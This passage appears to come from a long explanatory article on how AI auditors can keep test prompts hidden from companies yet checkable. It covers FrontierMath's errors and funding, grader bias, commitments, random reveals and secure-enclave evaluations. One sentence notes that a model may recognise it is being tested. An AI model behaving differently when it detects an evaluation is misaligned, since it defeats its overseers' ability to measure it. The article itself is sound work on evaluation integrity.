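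Outsiders could also have looked for errors in the public examples. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed the wording of one of these problems in January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. If the 12 public problems had been a random sample with the same error rate as the rest, about five would have been faulty, and the chance that none were would have been about 1 in 700. A few mathematicians could have checked all 12 and found good reason to doubt the 7% estimate.

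### Who paid for the test?

The errors in FrontierMath were honest mistakes, but Epoch AI had also announced the test without disclosing that OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch, but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's marketing used o3's FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and they reportedly didn't know about OpenAI's role even then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

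OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. In the LessWrong forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's side said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. A commenter urged Epoch AI to get that in writing. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a reader who saw o3's score in December 2024 and assumed that no AI company had seen the problems would have been wrong.

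Epoch AI then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, and its results pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. It also discloses payments for individual evaluations. xAI paid for one of Epoch AI's Grok 4 tests, and Google commissioned a longer study, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI says it kept editorial control in both cases.

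OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 non-public problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 and their solutions from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, we would expect the model to do better on those.

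This is reassuring but not conclusive. If the two groups of problems had been equally hard, GPT-5.2 Pro would have had only about a 1 in 50 chance of getting ten or more of its 15 successes from the withheld group. The withheld problems were therefore probably easier, or had fewer errors. Training might have raised the score on the other 28 problems from 10% to 18%, and nobody could tell from these figures. Epoch AI could find out by checking whether other companies' models show the same gap.

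Epoch AI can test any model it likes, but under the terms it published, it can't share OpenAI's problems and answers with anyone without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore stop an independent expert from checking a test of its own models.

### Raters that also sell training data

A rater can favour a client without leaking any prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises this concern about companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. The people who grade the models may have written some of the training data, and may then prefer models that write the way they do, even if they try to be fair.

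Bansal and Maini simulated this with AI models in place of the human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's response was better.

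| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

The judges differed by 93 verdicts, far more than chance would explain, and each rated the copy trained on its own answers more favorably than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini put the bias at 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both percentages come from the same 93 verdicts divided by different totals, so they can't show which judge was more biased. That would require a neutral judge. Perhaps the copy trained on Claude's answers really was better and GPT-4o underrated it.

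Human graders may favor their own style less than these models did, and Bansal and Maini saw no sign of the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Still, the experiment is a reason to worry about graders even when the prompts are secure. Publishing the prompts wouldn't remove this bias, but it would let other people grade the same responses. Bansal and Maini suggest that raters publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their ties to the companies they rate, and that different organizations handle training and testing.

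### A dispute over election answers

Sometimes a company accepts the prompts but objects to how the auditor sent them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface.

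Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted that in 2024 Anthropic had announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up sending users to a voting-information site. A tester using the developer interface would presumably never see the pop-up. The nonprofit's reply addressed the objection, but results described as "comparable" could still differ considerably. If it had collected 100 answers from each interface and about a third were wrong, the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates would have been about 13 percentage points. The nonprofit could settle most of the dispute by publishing separate results for each interface, with the number of answers and the dates.

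Other groups have asked chatbots their own election questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of responses to its general English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. Both figures are higher than the nonprofit's 14%, but they measure different things. Most of the responses in ISD's 29% were incomplete or unclear. Only 12% of all responses to those prompts were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the nonprofit's figure.

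So there is fairly good support, gathered without the nonprofit's prompts, for the general finding that chatbots often get voting information wrong. But an average across several chatbots can't confirm the figure for Claude, which would also be difficult to reproduce now, even with the prompts. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines and polling places vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election. A correct answer in October may be wrong by the next election, so the auditor has to keep dated copies of the responses and the official rules.

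### Would a public design have exposed these faults?

Truong and colleagues propose hiding a test's content but publishing its design, partly to answer such doubts. They also want raters to disclose who defines the test, because a rater that sells consulting or access might shape it to suit its clients.

| Fault | Would a public design have exposed it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tests in SWE-bench Verified | Only as a risk, since the tests came from real projects and nobody wrote them for this purpose | Reading the problems alongside failed attempts |
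| Leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified | Mostly, since they came from 12 public projects | Asking models to recite them |
| Errors in FrontierMath | No, the published estimate was 7% | Having experts check a random sample again |
| OpenAI's role in FrontierMath | Yes, if the design document covered funding and access | Testing models on problems OpenAI hasn't seen |
| Interface used in the election test | Yes | Separate results for each interface |
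| Graders who also write training data | Yes, if the rater listed its clients and the graders' other work | Having other people grade the same responses |

Publishing a test's design guards well against conflicts of interest and questionable settings, which the auditor knows about and can disclose, but poorly against errors the auditor hasn't noticed. FrontierMath's published error estimate was too low by a factor of six. Somebody has to read the prompts and answers to find such errors, so publishing the design while keeping them private isn't enough unless the auditor also lets a competent outsider read them.

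### What can an auditor publish without its prompts?

The self-harm auditor could release quite a lot. The details here are invented.

| Information | Example | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling plan | Clinicians wrote 1,000 single messages in English, 100 of them urgent | Notice that the test omits long conversations |
| Grading rules | A pass requires a helpline that works in the user's country | Object to an unfair rule |
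| Agreement between graders | Two clinicians agreed on 92% of 200 responses | Judge how many marks are matters of opinion |
| Margin of error | 78%, plus or minus 2.6 points, at 95% confidence | Ignore small gaps between chatbots |
| Access and dates | Developer interface, March 3–14, with the model version | Ask whether the public app behaves differently |
| Funding | A charity paid, and no AI company saw the prompts | Look for conflicts of interest |
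| Retired examples | 30 random prompts from last year, with responses and marks | Estimate how often the marks are wrong |

The clinicians agreed on 92% of the responses, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. If each clinician had passed 78% of the responses at random, they would still have agreed on 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement they closed, which here is (92 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 0.76.

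The auditor should also state what its margin of error means. Epoch AI's page for the original FrontierMath gives Gemini 3 Pro 38%, plus or minus 3%. With 290 problems, 3 points is about one standard error, so the usual 95% margin would be nearly 6 points. Epoch also discloses on that page that it counted ten problems as wrong because the connection to Google's servers kept failing. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved all ten, its score would have been more than three points higher. Readers can calculate both this difference and the 95% margin without seeing the problems.

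Retired examples are useful only if the auditor picks them at random, since anyone can find 30 good prompts. If a fifth of the auditor's marks were wrong, 30 random examples would have about a 1 in 800 chance of including no wrong marks. CAISI similarly suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. It also recommends publishing the settings. While reading other evaluators' transcripts, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they hadn't.

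Many evaluators leave out even basic facts. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues read 20 reports on leading AI models from October 2023 to February 2025. They scored each report's information on a topic as 0 for none, 1 for minimal and 2 for full.

| Topic | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Independent review and communication | 1.10 |
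| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were selected and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports got zero for access and resources. Goyal and colleagues showed that both can affect an audit's accuracy, so this is a serious omission. Seventeen reports got zero for selection and payment. Readers can guess who paid for companies' reports on their own models, which made up most of the 20, but all seven reports from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute) also got zero. Staufer and colleagues measured only what the reports disclosed, so these scores don't mean that the evaluations were poor or that anyone had bought them.

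## How can prompts be hidden and still be checked?

An auditor can let other people check its prompts for mistakes by publishing them after it stops using them, or by showing some to a few people while the test is still in use. It can also run the test on hardware that hides the prompts from the company entirely, but that doesn't help anyone find an error in the answer key.

### Retiring prompts and publishing them

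The simplest form of staged disclosure is rotation. After each round, the auditor retires some or all of its prompts, publishes them and writes new ones. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Benchmarking is Broken* for PeerBench, a testing platform they have prototyped. When PeerBench retires a test, it publishes the prompts, the models' responses, the scores and the reviewers' verdicts, and never uses those prompts to score another model. Anyone can then look for scoring errors, and each company can study every prompt its model failed.

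But these corrections come late. If the self-harm auditor publishes its 1,000 prompts a year after grading Cedar, and a reader then finds that 50 of Cedar's failures should have been passes, Cedar will have spent a year with a score of 78% instead of 83%. The auditor could publish the prompts with the grades, but then it would need 1,000 new ones for every round. MLCommons has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, so replacing them every round would be very expensive.

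Replacing a fifth of the prompts each year is cheaper but much less secure. Once the rotation is established, 800 of the 1,000 prompts in any test will already have passed through companies' servers, some of them four times.

Wohnig and colleagues think the fairest scores come from a test that is finished before any of the models are released. The auditor would test all the models at once and then throw the prompts away. They admit this is extremely demanding, and their prototype, PeerBench, instead scores new models as they arrive because developers don't like to wait. A company whose older model has already been tested on the current prompts may therefore have an advantage with its next model until PeerBench retires those prompts.

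The auditor also has to choose the new prompts carefully. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, for keeping only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose Alder and a new chatbot each fail 20% of all possible self-harm prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If the auditor keeps only prompts that Alder fails, Alder will score 0% and the new chatbot about 80%, though the two are equally good.

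### Comparing scores from different years

Rotating prompts makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot has improved or the new prompts are easier. Exam boards handle this with anchors, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes as questions or examinees shared by several versions of a test. Anchor prompts would have to stay in use for years, so companies would have more chances to collect them.

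Anchor examinees work better for AI than for people because an old model, unlike a student, learns nothing between one year's exam and the next. The auditor can download a model with openly available weights, keep it unchanged and run it on its own computers every year without showing any company the prompts.

Suppose this anchor model passes 80% of last year's prompts and 70% of this year's, while Cedar passes 78% both times. The anchor's odds of passing fell from 4 to 1 (80/20) to 2.33 to 1 (70/30), so the new prompts cut its odds by a factor of 1.71. Cedar's odds this year are 78/22, or 3.55 to 1. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 6.08 to 1, so Cedar would probably have passed about 86% of last year's prompts, an improvement of eight points even though its raw score hasn't changed. With 1,000 prompts a year and one anchor, the margin of error on that improvement is about four points either way.

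This is a simple case of item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is as well as how good each examinee is. The version in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* has three parameters for each prompt:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, a is how sharply the prompt separates good models from bad ones, and c is the chance that a model with very low ability passes. The calculation for Cedar sets a to 1 and c to 0 and treats all the prompts in a year as equally hard.

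*GIM* uses a model of this kind because raw averages on different subsets of its questions aren't comparable. A score of 70% on easy questions shows less ability than 70% on hard ones. The estimates also help its makers decide which questions have become too easy to keep.

The method can give wrong results if the anchor model has an unusual weakness. If it is bad at Spanish, for example, and the auditor adds Spanish prompts, the new test will look harder than it is for other models, and Cedar will get credit for an improvement it hasn't made. Using several different anchor models would reduce this risk.

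### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

When an auditor publishes a retired test, readers still have to trust that it used those prompts and didn't rewrite the embarrassing ones first. A commitment removes the need for that trust.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The auditor publishes the fingerprint of its prompt file before the test and the file itself afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the auditor can't later produce a different file that matches it.

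A plain hash wouldn't hide prompts from an AI company. Cedar's maker already has the 1,000 prompts in its logs, mixed with millions of real messages. If the auditor published a plain hash of each prompt, the maker could hash every message in the logs, look for matches and recover the whole test. The auditor can prevent this by attaching a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret, to each prompt before hashing it.

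Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give every item its own salt. The auditor can then publish one prompt with its salt, and anyone can check the prompt against its fingerprint without learning anything about the other 999. Their software salted and hashed a list of 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop.

The published list also shows how many prompts the test contains. Without it, a biased auditor could lower Cedar's score from 78% to about 73% by dropping 200 prompts that Cedar had passed. The auditor should also commit to the answer keys, the grading rules and the scoring formula. Otherwise it could look at the results and then choose a formula that put its favourite first, as the auditor of Alder and Birch could have done.

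A commitment proves that the test didn't change, but the test could still be bad. If Epoch AI had committed to the FrontierMath problems in 2024, the faulty ones would have matched their fingerprints. With a commitment alone, the company also learns nothing about its chatbot's failures and can game the test as easily as before.

### Letting chance choose the sample

An auditor can let readers judge a test's quality by revealing some of the prompts early, but readers need proof that the auditor chose those prompts at random.

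Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry that prevents the auditor from choosing which prompts to reveal. The auditor signs its list of fingerprints and registers the list with several independent servers. A public network of computers produces an unpredictable random number every three seconds, and the number produced two rounds after the auditor signs determines which prompts the auditor must reveal. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and readers should count a prompt that the auditor refuses to reveal as faulty. The draw is fair unless enough of the network's operators collude to control it, as long as at least one of the servers that readers rely on reports the correct time it received the list.

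If k of the n prompts are faulty and the draw reveals m prompts, the chance that none of the revealed prompts is faulty is C(n − k, m) / C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With 50 faulty prompts in 1,000 and a sample of 50, this chance is (950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951), or about 7%.

| Faulty prompts in 1,000 | Chance of missing them all with 50 revealed | With 100 revealed | With 200 revealed |
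|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 50 | 7% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

A small sample is therefore likely to expose a careless auditor but miss a few isolated mistakes. Missing those is acceptable for most ratings, since ten bad prompts in 1,000 can change a score by at most one point.

These figures hold only if readers recognise every faulty prompt they read, and FrontierMath's reviewers often missed faults. If readers notice each fault only half the time, the chance that they find nothing wrong in a sample of 50 rises from 7% to 28%.

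A dishonest auditor could also register the same test many times with different salts, wait for the draws and publish only the most flattering one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an auditor with ten faulty prompts and a sample of 100 would hide them all 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% with five. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit beforehand and having the servers accept only one list under that name. This fails if the auditor can invent a new name or identity and readers accept it.

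NoCherry's draw covers only the prompts on the list, so it can't reveal that the self-harm auditor forgot to include long conversations. Repeated draws also expose more of the test. An auditor that reveals a random 5% of the same 1,000 prompts every year will have exposed about 40% of them after ten years.

The protocol is still new. Karamuk and colleagues have tested it with three servers on a local network and plan to use it for a video test that several institutions will run.

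### Showing the prompts to a second auditor

A second auditor can read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement without revealing any of it to the companies. Detroit Edison similarly offered to show its aptitude test to a psychologist of the union's choice. The main drawback is the expert time required. If checking one prompt, response and mark takes five minutes, checking all 1,000 for one chatbot takes about 83 hours, and checking a sample of 50 takes about four.

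Which 50 responses the second auditor should check depends on the complaint. Suppose Cedar's maker suspects, correctly, that the auditor wrongly failed 50 of Cedar's 220 failing responses. A random 50 from the 220 failures would include about 11 of those mistakes, while a random 50 from the whole test would include only two or three. With the sample of failures, the second auditor could then estimate that Cedar's score should be 83%, give or take about two points. It should also check some of Cedar's passing responses, because correcting only the mistakes that hurt Cedar would be unfair to the other chatbots.

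PeerBench would use many reviewers instead of one. They would see small random portions of a live test as images that they can't easily copy, check those portions against the commitment, and rerun the scoring. Each test would need at least three reviews, and tests with better reviews would count for more in a model's score.

PeerBench's incentives for reviewers seem badly designed, though. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, and they can see earlier reviews of the same test. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a subtle mistake in an answer key therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it. An auditor would do better to collect the reviews separately and reward reviewers for finding faults that others confirm.

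A second auditor improves the marking but gives outsiders little to examine themselves. They have to trust two organisations instead of one, and should ask who chose and paid the second. The prompts could also leak from the second auditor.

### Showing a sample to the company

The second auditor doesn't have to tell the company anything about its chatbot's failures, so the first auditor may want to give the company a confidential sample too. If Cedar's maker received the same 50 failures as the second auditor, it could dispute the marks, and the second auditor could settle the dispute. The maker could also start on repairs, and the first auditor could test them with the remaining prompts.

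Cedar's maker should not choose the 50 marks, because it would pick the ones it was most likely to overturn. A reader who heard that 30 of 50 marks were wrong would then get a false impression of the other 170. A public random draw would protect both sides.

The auditor also has to give every other company a similar sample, or Cedar's maker will know more about the test than its competitors do. If there are ten companies and their samples don't overlap, the auditor would reveal half of the 1,000 prompts.

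### How a secure enclave works

Under every arrangement so far, the company still receives the prompts if the auditor tests a chatbot on the company's servers. The auditor can avoid this by running its own copy of the model if the weights are openly available. Companies rarely hand over the weights of their best proprietary models, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received them just to protect a test.

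A secure enclave can avoid this problem. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. In theory, this prevents the people who run the data centre from reading the memory.

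The company and the auditor also need to know what software is running inside the enclave. The chip produces an attestation, a signed set of hashes covering each layer of software as it loads. If the software is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, either side can compile its own copy, hash it and compare. A match shows that the enclave is running that program. Somebody still has to read the program to make sure it doesn't send the prompts to the company.

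### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret questions.

The organisations first exchanged fake versions of the model and the data, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. Both then reviewed and approved the code. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including only 71 seconds of computing. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions. An auditor that wrote its grading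 rules into the code would therefore reveal them to the company.

### The 2026 trial

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had done this with real secrets, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI ran one test with prompts from MLCommons. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

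MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. They covered self-harm, hate speech, violent crime, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The company gathers its model and the code that runs it, and the auditor gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
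3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the test.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, and may black out trade secrets in the code.
6. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
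7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to one side or both, as they agreed.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them. Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The trial didn't fully carry out step 6. Google would have had to rewrite some of its proprietary code so that AVERI could inspect it or check it against the approved list, and Trask and colleagues considered that too much work for this project. They told AVERI, which accepted the setup. There is no sign that the uninspected code leaked anything, but AVERI couldn't read the code to rule out a leak.

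Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't fully reproduce parts of the operating system. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this meant AVERI had to trust Google more.

The auditor's protection also depends on who runs the data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That assurance is weaker here because this enclave ran on Google Cloud and Google also owned the model, which gave the cloud provider an interest in the prompts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves aren't designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, so users have to judge separately whether its location is secure. A neutral cloud provider would give an auditor more protection, though Google would then have to trust that provider with its encrypted model.

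Ordinary programming mistakes can also defeat an enclave. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one case in which the system loaded some configuration files after taking the hashes for the attestation. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to run malicious code while the attestation still looked normal.

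Even so, the 2026 trial protected AVERI's prompts much better than a promise from Google not to look at the logs would have. Google would have had to defeat or subvert its own security system to read the prompts, whereas with only a promise it could have opened a log file.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trial can't be used to judge how safe the model is. They all work for organisations that took part, so an outside review of the setup would be useful. The trial also used a model that fits on a single graphics chip, and the researchers expect the largest models to need clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet tried.

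### What an enclave costs

Enclaves slow modern chips down very little. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports less than 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a large one. The main burden in both trials was the time people spent on legal agreements and on reading each other's code.

Older hardware is much slower and more expensive to run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running a small Llama model in an enclave without a graphics chip. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave itself only doubled the price, and the slower chip accounted for the rest. If each of the self-harm auditor's 1,000 prompts and its response totaled 500 tokens, the test would cost $29 instead of 60 cents and take about three days instead of 40 minutes.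 Most auditors could accept that, so the legal work is probably the bigger obstacle for a small charity.

### What an enclave hides from the company and the public

An enclave that protects the prompts also hides the failures from the company. After the AVERI test, Google DeepMind couldn't have looked up a response that AVERI had marked as harmful, or disputed the mark, unless AVERI chose to share the response. The auditor therefore has to decide separately how much feedback to give. It can still send the company a description of each fault or a random sample of failures.

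The public can't check the grading in this arrangement any more easily than in an ordinary hidden test. Schnabl and colleagues' design makes errors harder to catch in one respect. Their enclave releases only a single overall result, so nobody would read the responses, and a mistake by the automated grader could go unnoticed. AVERI avoided this problem by having its staff read the responses.

As with a test through the developer interface, the model in the enclave may differ from the product that people use, and the company can replace it the day after the audit. To check for differences, the auditor could send a few hundred expendable prompts to both the enclave and the public app and compare the pass rates.

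Schnabl and colleagues propose a more thorough solution to the problem of replaced models. Their enclave publishes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The company then runs its public service in an enclave too, so each user can get proof that a reply came from the model identified in that record. A company would need a new audit every time it changed the model, which might be too often to be practical.

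Their prototype also shows how easily the tested model can differ from the real one. They compressed the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. The enclave can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike.

Finally, an enclave can't stop the model itself from recognising a test.

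### The arrangements compared

An auditor can combine most of these arrangements, since their strengths and weaknesses differ.

| Arrangement | Is the rating harder to game? | Can others check it? | Does it help the company repair faults? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing and publishing the whole test each round | Yes, though companies can still train for the kind of test | Yes, but only after the grade is out | Yes, with every failure | A new test every round |
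| Commitment | No | Only that the test didn't change | No | Almost nothing |
| Random sample for the public | No, and the revealed prompts are lost | Yes for common faults, poorly for rare ones | A little | Replacing the revealed prompts |
| Second auditor | No | Yes, if readers trust the second auditor | Only if someone passes on the failures | Expert time |
| Confidential sample for the company | No, and the shared prompts are lost | By the company, but not by the public | Yes | Replacing the shared prompts |
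| Secure enclave | Yes, by keeping prompts out of the company's logs | Only which software ran | No | Legal agreements and code review |
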